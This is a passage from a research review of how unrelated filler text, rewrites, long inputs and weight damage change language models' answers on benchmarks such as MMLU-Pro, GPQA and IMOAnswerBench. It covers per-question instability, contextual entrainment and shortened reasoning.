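| AUROC, clean margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| AUROC, all three measurements | 0.953 | 0.910 |

The clean margin predicts failures well on its own, as it would under either a common shift or a random disturbance. The other two measurements improve the prediction because rewrites of the same question differ in their effect. But they are of limited use as a warning, because a tester needs the original question, the right answer and access to the model's internal states, and must first run the rewritten question through most of the layers. The researchers had also chosen the layers by looking at the same set of questions. When they applied the Qwen formula to ReClor, a test of logical reading, it did worse than the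 clean margin alone, with an AUROC of 0.926 against 0.956. A variant that used the later displacement instead of the growth reached 0.978. This comparison included only 15 failures, so all three figures are uncertain.

Qwen failed on 93 of the 399 questions under at least one of the six rewrites. If the same number of failures had been spread at random over all the rewrites, they would have affected about 158 questions, so some questions were clearly more prone to failure than others. But Qwen failed only one question under all six rewrites, and it answered each of the other 92 correctly under at least one.

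These 92 questions provide 625 pairs of a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question. Both rewrites in a pair have the same clean margin, so the margin can't explain why only one failed. The failed rewrite had the larger displacement in 68% of the pairs and the larger growth in 78%, and a combination of the two identified the failed rewrite in 81%. The kind of rewrite alone identified it in 62%. If all rewrites of a given kind caused the same shift, the kind should have done about as well as the internal measurements. The gap suggests that the damage depended on how each rewrite affected the particular question. However, some rewrites may have changed the question's meaning. A later AI-assisted check of 100 questions accepted all the examples of two kinds of rewrite and 61 examples of a third, and rejected all the examples of the other three. On the accepted rewrites, the AUROC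 was still 0.953, but there were only 19 failures.

Other results on ReClor are more direct evidence against a common shift. In one group of rewrites that Qwen still answered correctly, the margin fell in 154 cases and rose in 160, whereas a common shift would have lowered it in all of them. The direction of the internal change mattered too. On the MMLU questions, Hu and colleagues took 44 failed rewrites and replaced part of the displacement's direction with the corresponding part from a successful rewrite of the same question, keeping the displacement's size and growth the same. This corrected 75% of the answers (33 of 44), compared with about 39% for random directions.

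The researchers also tested whether the same rewrites failed when only the order of the answer options changed. They used new ReClor questions and rotated the options through four orders, keeping the 189 questions that Qwen answered correctly in every order before rewriting. Of 538 rewrites, 32 failed in at least one order:

| Number of orders in which the rewrite failed | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| One | 28 |
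| Two | 3 |
| Three | 1 |
| Four | 0 |

The facts, reasoning and rewritten text were the same in all four answer orders. If some questions were weak because of their content, their rewrites should have failed in more than one order. But in 28 of 32 cases, moving the right answer to any other position avoided the failure. A fixed list of weak questions would therefore have predicted these failures poorly.

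A common shift could still explain part of this result, because the margin on the original question also depends on the order of the options. An earlier experiment found 27 failures in the original order, but this test excluded 12 of them because Qwen did not clearly get the unaltered question right in some other order. So a question can be borderline when the right answer is at A and secure when it is at C. This test is stronger evidence against a fixed set of weak questions than against a common shift that affects whichever questions are borderline in a given order.

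### Damage to the model's weights

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found a pattern much closer to a general impairment, but they damaged the model rather than its context. They altered the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses for every question. In eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, they added random noise to the weights, set some to zero, or removed neurons or whole layers. They also applied three methods engineers use to compress models. After each kind of damage, they tested the models on 16 tasks in four answer formats.

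For each task in a given format, they measured c, the share of the original accuracy above chance that remained. A single formula fitted most of the results:

c ≈ exp(−n × h).

The strength of the damage, h, is the same for all tasks, while the fragility, n, depends on the task and format. If h is 0.5, tasks with fragilities of 0.2, 1 and 2 keep 90%, 61% and 37% of their original accuracy above chance. Raising h to 1 reduces these to 82%, 37% and 14%. The losses are unequal, but the tasks always fail in the same order and none improves. This differs from a Rasch common shift because each task has its own sensitivity to the damage.

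Tasks failed in much the same order under different kinds of random damage to the same model, with a median correlation of 0.90 in task fragility. The order was also similar under compression, with a median correlation of 0.875. In every model, tasks with smaller margins before the damage failed earlier, and the margin predicted the order better than the original accuracy did in six of the seven models compared. The pattern extended to single facts, as the capital cities that a model could no longer name after random damage tended to be those it could no longer name after compression.

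Evidence for a general impairment from bad context would have to show that very different disturbances produce nearly the same ranking of losses. There is less reason to expect this from context, because the model processes the added text together with the question, and the same passage can affect two questions differently.

The shared order had limits even for damaged weights. Under GPTQ, which stores weights with fewer digits, the order in one model was almost unrelated to the order in another (median correlation 0.095). Only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model (62.5%) kept their place in the order on tasks with long answers, including step-by-step reasoning and programming. The researchers had specified 75% in advance, so they limit their conclusion to short answers. A ranking based on short answers may be a poor guide to what fails first in models that write long reasoning traces.

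## Unrelated text placed before a question

The unrelated text in the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues consisted of invented words. They made up a vocabulary of 10,000 of them, leaving out letter strings that are common in English, and drew on it for ten passages of 10,000 tokens each. One begins "nwz grfogdm qzdk cfkywa dhnypju". The model received a passage as a separate message just before the question. The questions came from four tests:

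- MMLU-Pro: 500 multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects
- GPQA-Diamond: 190 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE): 500 very hard questions with open answers
- SimpleQA Verified: 500 short questions about facts, also with open answers

The eight models gave 20 answers per question in each condition and were prompted to include a brief explanation. Six of the models answered without a reasoning trace. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and gemini-3.1-flash-lite, were run at their lowest reasoning setting because their reasoning can't be turned off.

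The table gives results for four models on two of the tests. INS is the average size of the change on a question, and WTD is the average loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions, both with the noise floor subtracted. Accuracy is in percent, and the other columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without context | Average change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
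| gpt-5.5 | SimpleQA | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-5.4 | SimpleQA | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | MMLU-Pro | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | SimpleQA | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | SimpleQA | 34.5 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |

In 21 of the 32 combinations of model and test, average accuracy changed by less than one point. INS was usually much larger because it is roughly the sum of the gains and losses per question, while the average change is the difference between them. The two figures together therefore give an estimate of each. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-5.4 lost about 3.4 points per question and gained about 1.3, while gemini-3.1-flash-lite lost about 1.8 and gained about 4.1. On GPQA, 10,000 tokens of random letters raised gemini-3.1-flash-lite's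 accuracy from 57.2% to 65.7%.

Among the models that answered without reasoning, gpt-5.5 was the steadiest, with an INS below 5 points and a WTD below 13 on all four tests. On MMLU-Pro it was slightly less accurate than gpt-5.4 but had a much lower WTD, so its stability there did not come from higher accuracy.

On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of the questions with the largest gains and the tenth with the largest losses together account for 88.3% of the total absolute change. Chance alone would produce a similar figure, so this is not strong evidence of item-specific failure. Models answer most of these questions either always right or always wrong, so sampling noise is also concentrated in a minority of them. The noise floors that Zhang and colleagues report for MMLU-Pro imply that, if the unrelated text had no effect, the two tenths would still account for between about 85% and nearly 100% of the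 change, depending on the model.

Split-half reliability is better evidence that the changes are real. It averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, 0.62 on GPQA, 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.50 on HLE. For Mistral-Large-3 it was close to 0.9 on every test but HLE. A few results were much less reproducible, such as gpt-oss-120b's on GPQA (0.22).

### Which questions change

Zhang and colleagues found almost no sign that unrelated text affects the same questions in every model. If it did, a tester could identify those questions once and warn everyone about them.

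| What was compared | Correlation of the changes |
|---|---|
| Different models, MMLU-Pro | 0.00 |
| Different models, SimpleQA | 0.00 |
| Different kinds of unrelated text, gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 0.37 |
| Different kinds of unrelated text, gpt-5.4, SimpleQA | 0.24 |
| 10 and 100 tokens of invented words, gpt-5.4 | 0.59 |
| 10 and 10,000 tokens of invented words, gpt-5.4 | 0.08 |
| 10 and 100 tokens of invented words, gpt-5.5 | 0.54 |
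| 10 and 10,000 tokens of invented words, gpt-5.5 | 0.24 |

The worst-hit questions overlapped only slightly between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average overlap (the number of questions on both models' lists divided by the number on either list) was 0.09, compared with 0.05 for random lists. With 50 questions per list, that is about eight shared questions, compared with five by chance. The lists of most improved questions overlapped by the same amount. Questions of medium difficulty could explain this small excess, since those are the questions where most models can both improve and get worse.

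Unrelated text can affect even two versions of the same model differently. In tests on small downloadable models, there was almost no correlation (0.01) between the changes in a base version of Gemma, which had only learned to predict text, and those in the version trained to follow instructions.

Three kinds of context each caused instability in gpt-5.4: random tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which it had already answered 20 other questions from the same test. The earlier questions and answers produced the highest INS on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Random tokens produced the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA.

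The positive correlations between these contexts suggest that gpt-5.4 is weak on particular questions. But the researchers describe only one set of answers without context for each question, and comparing every context with that same set may have inflated the correlations. Judging by the split-half reliabilities, this would add about 0.08 on MMLU-Pro and about 0.2 on SimpleQA, which is most of the 0.24 observed there. The evidence is clearer for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose changes correlated at 0.70 between kinds of context. It is one of the small models for which the researchers used answer probabilities instead of samples.

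Length also affects which questions change. As few as ten tokens of invented words caused some instability. For gpt-5.4, WTD kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for gpt-5.5 it leveled off after 100. In gpt-5.4, the correlation between the questions affected by ten tokens and those affected by 10,000 was 0.08, no higher than shared noise would produce. This suggests that longer text does more than strengthen the same disturbance, so a short trial is almost no help in predicting which questions this model will miss after a long passage.

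Zhang and colleagues also looked for properties of a question that predict how unrelated text changes a model's success rate. They had three models flag questions that were ambiguous or left out necessary information, but the number of flags was unrelated to the size or direction of the change in gpt-5.4. The model's own uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the success rate without context, better predicted the size of the change. They used separate sets of answers to measure uncertainty and the change, and found a correlation of 0.21 between uncertainty and the squared change. Sampling noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. The correlation between uncertainty and the direction of the change was close to zero.

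### New mistakes and corrected ones

One of the simplest questions in the study was to compute 22 / 2 + 9 and choose from ten options. In the researchers' example, gpt-5.4 began with the wrong option, 19, both with and without random letters before the question. Without the letters, it then calculated that 11 + 9 is 20 and corrected its answer. With them, it wrote that 11 + 9 is 19 and kept the wrong answer.

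Zhang and colleagues examined the questions on which gpt-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. For each question, they paired correct responses from the better condition with wrong ones from the worse condition, and gpt-5.5 classified the error. The table shows the percentage of errors of each type. "Added" means the error appeared with the context, and "removed" means it disappeared.

| Error | MMLU-Pro, added | MMLU-Pro, removed | HLE, added | HLE, removed |
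|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 61.6 | 36.8 | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| Wrong rule or inference | 24.7 | 21.1 | 38.8 | 42.9 |
| Wrong fact | 7.4 | 21.1 | 34.4 | 12.9 |
| Wrong problem solved | 6.3 | 21.1 | 19.4 | 31.4 |

Calculation errors were also the largest group of new mistakes on GPQA, at 42.9%. On SimpleQA, almost all the changes in both directions concerned wrong facts. In one example, gpt-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as second in its 2018–19 Champions League group, but named Napoli when the random letters came before the question.

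The unrelated text added calculation errors to some answers and removed them from others. The excess of new calculation errors on MMLU-Pro and GPQA might mean that the text impairs calculation rather than reasoning as a whole. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE, answers to the wrong problem made up a larger share of the removed errors than of the added ones. For example, when asked which of several "vowels" lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, gpt-5.4 chose Z, which is not a vowel, without the text and correctly chose E with it. These shares cover only the questions with large changes in one model, so they don't measure the rate of calculation errors over the whole test.

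Reasoning before answering prevented many of the failures. On MMLU-Pro, raising gpt-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both INS and WTD and nearly closed the gap with gpt-5.5. At low effort, the model wrote only about 129 tokens on average. Its accuracy without context also rose from 81.2% to 87.9%, so it may have been more stable partly because fewer questions were borderline.

For gpt-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, an instruction to think step by step had a similar effect. Its WTD fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA. On SimpleQA it fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because a model can check a sum by redoing it but has no similar way to check a fact it recalls, such as the name of a team.

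Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not remove the remaining failures, and WTD did not fall for either gpt-5.4 or gpt-5.5. The researchers read some of gpt-5.4's failures at high effort and found that calculation errors had largely disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

### Instability during training

The developers of Olmo 3 released versions of the model saved during training, which most companies don't do. Zhang and colleagues tested these versions on MMLU, an older and easier exam than MMLU-Pro, with 1,000 tokens of context. INS and WTD rose gradually along with accuracy during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, midtraining, INS and WTD jumped and then settled at lower values.

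The stages that turn the model into an assistant made it less stable again. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses, hardly changed accuracy but raised INS and WTD substantially. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses then raised accuracy and instability together. Two other small models showed the same difference between base and finished versions:

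| Model | Accuracy | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, finished | 73.8 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| gemma-4-12B, base | 58.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| gemma-4-12B, finished | 78.5 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

A base version's lower accuracy has less room to fall, but that can't explain the Qwen result, where accuracy rose by only 1.3 points while WTD rose by more than half. The choice of training data may matter too. Two versions of Olmo 3 midtrained from the same early version had similar accuracy, but WTD was 20.0 points after midtraining on question-and-answer material and 16.1 after midtraining on mathematics and code.

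*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports the opposite trend for changes to the prompt. Robustness rose with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of its variation across the paper's models and datasets. This result and the previous one are compatible if instability first grows, as a model gains knowledge it can lose, and then shrinks as the model approaches a perfect score. The two results also concern different disturbances, and a model that gives the same answer to several versions of a prompt may still change its answer after 10,000 tokens of random letters.

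### Whether a common shift fits

Zhang and colleagues estimated that if the unrelated text had shifted gpt-5.4's log-odds of a correct answer equally on every question, it would have lowered them by 0.19. A shift of that size reduces a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 45%, and no question could lose more than about 4.7 points. Yet accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of the MMLU-Pro questions fell 29 points, even when measured with split samples. An equal shift also can't explain why accuracy improved on some questions, or why texts of different lengths lowered it on different questions.

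The researchers then simulated 200 experiments in which every question shifted by exactly 0.19. The correlation between a question's uncertainty and its squared change stayed between −0.02 and 0.04 in these simulations, well below the observed value of 0.21. This is evidence against a small uniform loss, but weaker evidence against a random disturbance that pushes some questions up and others down by larger amounts, because the researchers did not simulate one.

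There may still be a small general loss beyond the changes on individual questions. Average accuracy fell in 20 of the 32 combinations of model and test and rose in nine, and the mean change was about −0.5 points. On SimpleQA it fell for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest drop, losing 5.9 points there with an INS of 6.9, so it had almost no gains. The worst-hit tenth of the questions accounted for less than half of its losses, so this result comes closest to a general impairment. But the model's average changed by only 0.2 points on each of the other tests, so the damage seems limited to its recall of facts.

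Mistral-Large-3 also lost more than it gained. On MMLU-Pro, it lost about 6.0 points per question and gained 2.4. Its losses were far more concentrated. The worst-hit tenth of the questions accounted for about four fifths of the losses on MMLU-Pro and nine tenths on SimpleQA, with an average drop of around 50 points in that group. This could be a partial impairment, in which the context disables something that only some questions need. The analysis of error types covered only gpt-5.4, so we can't tell from it whether the questions Mistral lost points on share a step or a subject.

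These results come from models that wrote little or nothing before answering, but people often use current models with reasoning switched on. At low, medium or high reasoning effort, unrelated text changed the average accuracy of gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro by at most 0.6 points, and far fewer questions were unstable. There is therefore good evidence that unrelated text changes answers in both directions when models from mid-2026 answer quickly. The evidence for long reasoning covers only a few models on one test, too little to show whether the remaining failures follow the same pattern.

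### Meaningless tokens that improve answers

Several experiments have found that meaningless text can raise average accuracy. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put a long row of repeated symbols, such as slashes, between the general instructions and a mathematics problem. All six open models they tested improved on two tests, averaged over five runs, though the gains were mostly small. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 72.3% to 74.6% on MATH-500, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 41.8% to 42.1%. The type, number and position of the symbols all affected the result, and Zhang and colleagues describe the number as carefully tuned. Trying many lengths and reporting the best one will produce some gain by chance.

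The proposed explanation begins with attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different tokens. At each position, the attention weights add up to 1, so thousands of additional tokens reduce the share left for the question even if each receives very little weight. Because the symbols are identical, their contributions also add up in nearly the same direction. The result is approximately

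new attention output = λ × old output + a constant shift,

where λ is slightly less than 1. According to Shi and colleagues, this change makes fewer of the values in the model's first layer lie close to zero, which strengthens the signals for digits and operators. They obtained similar gains by adjusting those values directly, without the symbols. If they are right, the internal change is much the same for every question, but some answers may still improve while others get worse.

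Filler produces larger gains when it comes after the question. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) made two large open models answer immediately, with rows of dots or numbers between the question and the answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on problems such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. The same filler placed before the question brought no gain.

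These models compute each token from the text up to that point, so dots can hold intermediate results for a question only if they come after it. To test whether they do, Brauer and colleagues took the stored internal values at the dots for one question and inserted them into the processing of another. On the questions that add a number to a fact, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second. Extra room for calculation therefore can't explain improvements in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where the random letters always came before the question.

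Filler that raises overall accuracy still makes some answers worse. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, a row of numbers changed 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right. The reported McNemar test implies that about 80 changed from right to wrong, although some of these changes would have occurred between identical runs.

Models also differ in how they respond to the same filler. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that counting from 1 to 300 after the problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when it answered without reasoning. Placeholder Latin text worked equally well. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%, and hardly changed gpt-5.2's.

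Repeating the question is a more reliable way to improve quick answers. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly lowered it. Padding the input to the same length with periods did not help, so the gain must come from the second copy of the question rather than the added length.

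### Contextual entrainment

A model is more likely to write a token that has already appeared in its context, even if the token has nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They put a random word, such as "Promotion", before unfinished statements of fact, including one about the color of a mango's flesh. GPT-2 XL and all four Llama models they tested became more likely to continue the statement with that word. Words from the context typically had a probability between 0.001% and 0.1% without it, and the context could multiply this by 10 to 100. Such an increase will seldom change the answer unless the model was already unsure of it.

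Entrainment can also help. Without context, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely endings for "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were "love" and "football". After a sentence about the main language of Russia, they included "Spanish". On another question, the same sentence might only make "Russian" more likely, so entrainment can help on some questions and hurt on others.

The effect depends on a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Niu and colleagues identified 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for questions about capital cities. They told the model that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. Switching off the 36 heads raised the correct answer's lead over "Moscow" from 2.0 to 7.8 log-odds. The heads involved were partly different for other kinds of question.

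*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were less affected by a false statement about the question but more affected by a random word. It tested seven older Cerebras-GPT models, ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As the models grew, the boost to the false answer's score after a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost to a random word's score after that word appeared rose from 0.82 to 1.97. A boost of 1.97 multiplies the word's odds against any other token by about seven if the other token's score stays the same. A second family of models, Pythia, showed the same two trends.

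Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency for whole sentences in 26 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. To test how much of the lost accuracy comes from entrainment, they switched off 2 to 4% of the attention heads in six models, which roughly halved entrainment on average. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, adding a true statement about a different case, such as which country Paris is in before a question about Tokyo, lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, and switching off the heads restored 4.5 of them. In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the same kind of statement lowered accuracy by 53.7 points and switching off the heads restored only 1.5, so other effects of the context must have caused most of that loss.

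Entrainment explains even less of the instability caused by invented words. Those words hardly overlap with the questions or answer options, so making them more likely should not favor one option over another, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that copying alone can't account for their results. Entrainment could matter more when the context consists of earlier questions and answers, which are full of option letters and familiar phrases. That kind of context produced the highest INS for gpt-5.4. The researchers suggest this is because it closely resembles the task, but their experiment did not separate that explanation from entrainment.

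## Long inputs and shortened reasoning

Most of the models in the experiments with unrelated text wrote little or nothing before they answered. When a model reasons at length, added text may also impair it by changing how much reasoning it does. If a long input made a model check its answers less often on every question, the change in behavior would be general, even if only some answers were wrong. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found a change of this kind in five reasoning models released in 2025 and early 2026.

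### One problem in four contexts

Each model received the same problems in four ways:

- alone
- after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, under the heading "Old data"
- as the second turn of a conversation, after an unrelated problem
- in one message with another, independent problem

The problems came from IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad mathematics problems with short answers, and from GPQA-Diamond. The models could write up to 80,000 tokens of reasoning, so they rarely reached the limit. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed in parentheses by the length of the reasoning trace as a percentage of its length when the problem was given alone. For paired problems, accuracy and length are both averaged over the two problems.

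| Model | Test | Alone | After the plays | Second turn | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | IMO | 74.5 | 67.8 (57) | 67.0 (60) | 62.4 (70) |
| Gemma 4 31B | IMO | 72.7 | 67.0 (68) | 71.0 (81) | 52.8 (61) |
| gpt-oss-120b | IMO | 73.8 | 64.0 (49) | 69.3 (82) | 64.0 (72) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | IMO | 82.8 | 80.3 (86) | 82.5 (94) | 67.0 (59) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | IMO | 74.8 | 70.8 (79) | 72.8 (103) | 65.0 (66) |
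| Qwen3.5-27B | GPQA | 85.1 | 82.1 (56) | 83.8 (38) | 83.6 (59) |
| Gemma 4 31B | GPQA | 84.1 | 82.6 (56) | 78.5 (37) | 79.8 (61) |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA | 78.3 | 57.6 (34) | 72.5 (42) | 64.0 (69) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPQA | 89.6 | 89.6 (84) | 88.7 (26) | 89.4 (61) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA | 81.6 | 78.0 (69) | 73.2 (42) | 70.7 (69) |

Traces became shorter in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and average accuracy also fell in 29. Chance can easily produce a difference of two or three points on 400 problems, so several of the individual drops mean little on their own, but accuracy fell almost every time. The instability that Zhang and colleagues found with invented words went in both directions, so it would have raised some of the averages as well.

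The largest loss from the plays was on GPQA, where gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6% and wrote about a third as much reasoning as it did without them. Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy on the same test. Shorter reasoning did not always mean a much lower score. In the second turn of a conversation, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% less on GPQA and lost only 0.9 points. gpt-oss-120b wrote almost as little in the second turn as after the plays, but scored 72.5%.

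The subject of the added text made little difference. When the researchers replaced the plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, gpt-oss-120b's score on IMOAnswerBench went from 64.0% to 63.5%, and Qwen3.5-27B's went from 67.8% to 68.0%. The amount of text mattered more. On the easier problems of MATH-500, adding a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 18%, and adding much longer texts shortened them by about half. The effect was also much stronger in reasoning mode, where a long text shortened the model's traces on the same test by 53%, compared with only 19% for its ordinary responses.

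### Less checking after the first answer

Rodionov and colleagues first checked some of Qwen3-32B's traces for confusion and found no sign that it had misunderstood the task. The traces occasionally included a remark that the plays were irrelevant to the problem, and then the reasoning continued.

They then located the point in each trace where a possible answer first appeared. The table gives average token counts on MATH-500 when the problem is presented alone and when it follows a long text.

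| Model | Up to the first answer, alone | Up to the first answer, long text | After the first answer, alone | After the first answer, long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 | 698 | 2,624 | 1,677 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 | 516 | 4,115 | 2,029 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 | 638 | 1,273 | 589 |

The models reached a first answer only slightly earlier with the long text than without it. At least 90% of the shortening came after that answer, when a model repeats a calculation, tries another method or looks for mistakes. After a sentence that stated a final answer, Qwen3-32B ended its reasoning 68% of the time with the long text and 57% without it.

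The traces themselves might have caused this. If a solution looks cleaner, for example, there may be less reason to check it. To rule this out, the researchers took traces that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 again with different amounts of text in front of the problem:

| | No added text | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
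| Reasoning ended | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| Continuation contained "wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| Continuation contained "but" | 46% | 38% | 20% |

The reasoning up to the cut was identical in all three columns, so the added text must have caused the difference. The result is less clear in other models. When Qwen3.5-27B continued traces it had written after a long text, 11.0% ended with the text present and 3.1% without it. For Gemma 4 31B, 16.1% ended with or without the text, although an earlier conversation turn raised the share to 32.9%.

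Misplaced confidence may be part of the reason. The researchers interrupted Qwen3-32B near the end of its traces and had it rate its confidence in the partial solution. For traces written without added text, the model gave the highest rating to 62.0% when it judged them without added text, and to 90.4% of the same traces when 16,000 tokens of added text preceded the problem. On a numerical scale the difference was smaller, 85.9% against 90.4%.

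Making the model check its work again did not fully make up for the checks missing from its reasoning. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of traces from the Shakespeare condition on IMOAnswerBench and let the model continue, with the plays either kept in the prompt or removed.

| Accuracy | After the plays | Extra check, plays kept | Extra check, plays removed | Problem alone |
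|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 74.5 |

In Gemma, removing the plays before the check recovered most of the loss, so the check seems to work less well with a long text in the context. In Qwen3.5-27B, a check without the plays recovered only 1.5 of the 6.7 points lost. The model's errors must have been harder to undo by then, or one extra check was not enough.

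### Which problems lose accuracy

The shortening after the plays was consistent across the olympiad problems for each of the five models (p < 10⁻¹⁰ in a paired test). Rodionov and colleagues also ran Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b 50 times on each of 30 selected problems, alone and after the plays. They sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard by the model's accuracy on the problem alone. The loss of accuracy, however, fell disproportionately on the medium and hard problems.

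If the researchers used the same runs to group the problems and to measure the change, regression to the mean would have made the easy problems appear to get worse and the hard ones appear to improve. This would have weakened the pattern they found, so regression to the mean can't have created it.

A uniform cut in checking is enough to produce such a pattern. Suppose that a model's first answer is right with probability q, and that its later checks repair a wrong first answer with probability r. If checks never spoil a right answer, the chance of success is

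q + (1 − q) × r.

The next table shows what happens if an added text halves r on every problem. The starting values are invented.

| Problem | First answer right | Errors repaired | Success before | Success after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 40% | 97% | 96% | 1 |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 28% | 19% | 9 |

If the model checks its work less, it loses little accuracy on easy problems because it has few errors to correct. An equal drop in log-odds on every problem would also have little effect on easy problems and the most on borderline ones, so a loss on medium problems fits both explanations. The explanations differ on problems the model usually gets wrong at first and corrects only through long checking, where less checking could lower accuracy more than an equal drop would. Three groups of about ten problems are too coarse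 to test this.

Less checking could even help on some questions, because models sometimes reach a right answer and then change it to a wrong one when they keep reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues suggest that shorter traces may reduce such overthinking on easy problems.

The group averages don't show whether accuracy fell by a similar amount on all the medium problems or sharply on only a few. It would also help to know whether the plays and the earlier conversation turn reduce accuracy on the same problems, and whether the same problems are affected in different models. If reduced checking were the main cause, the vulnerable problems would be those a model solves only after correcting itself, and a tester could identify them in advance from reasoning traces written without the added text.

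### When the model can find what it needs

Reduced checking can't explain every loss from long inputs, because models that answer at once also suffer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested five models from 2024 and early 2025. They divided each problem into evidence, which held the necessary facts, and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. There were four tasks:

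- VarSum gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of them.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic problems, here with working steps included in the evidence.
- MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, required only an option number here, so there was no reasoning to shorten.
- HumanEval asks for short programs.

A model can do worse on a long input even when it can still find the relevant passage. To test the usual explanation, that the model fails to find it, the researchers had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3, copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama copied 97.0% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

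The title's "perfect retrieval" is a little too strong. At 30,000 tokens, Llama's rate of exact copying fell by 17 points on VarSum, and Mistral's fell by 29 points on MMLU. At 15,000 tokens, though, Mistral still copied the MMLU problems as well as before, but its accuracy on them had dropped by 16.9 points. A more serious objection is that copying and solving were tested in separate trials, so a model that can copy a passage on request may still fail to use it when it is only asked to solve the problem.

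Du and colleagues next tried to remove the distraction while keeping the length. They replaced the essays with blank spaces, then moved the spaces in front of the evidence so that the evidence and question were next to each other. Finally, they masked the filler, so the model could not attend to it but the other tokens kept their position numbers. The table shows how many points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of filler in each case.

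| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Spaces in between | Spaces in front | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 96–97 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | 63 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 57 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

In one example with 25,000 spaces, the model correctly restated that x₂ equals 100 and that x₃ equals x₂ + 46, then replied that it did not have the value of x₂.

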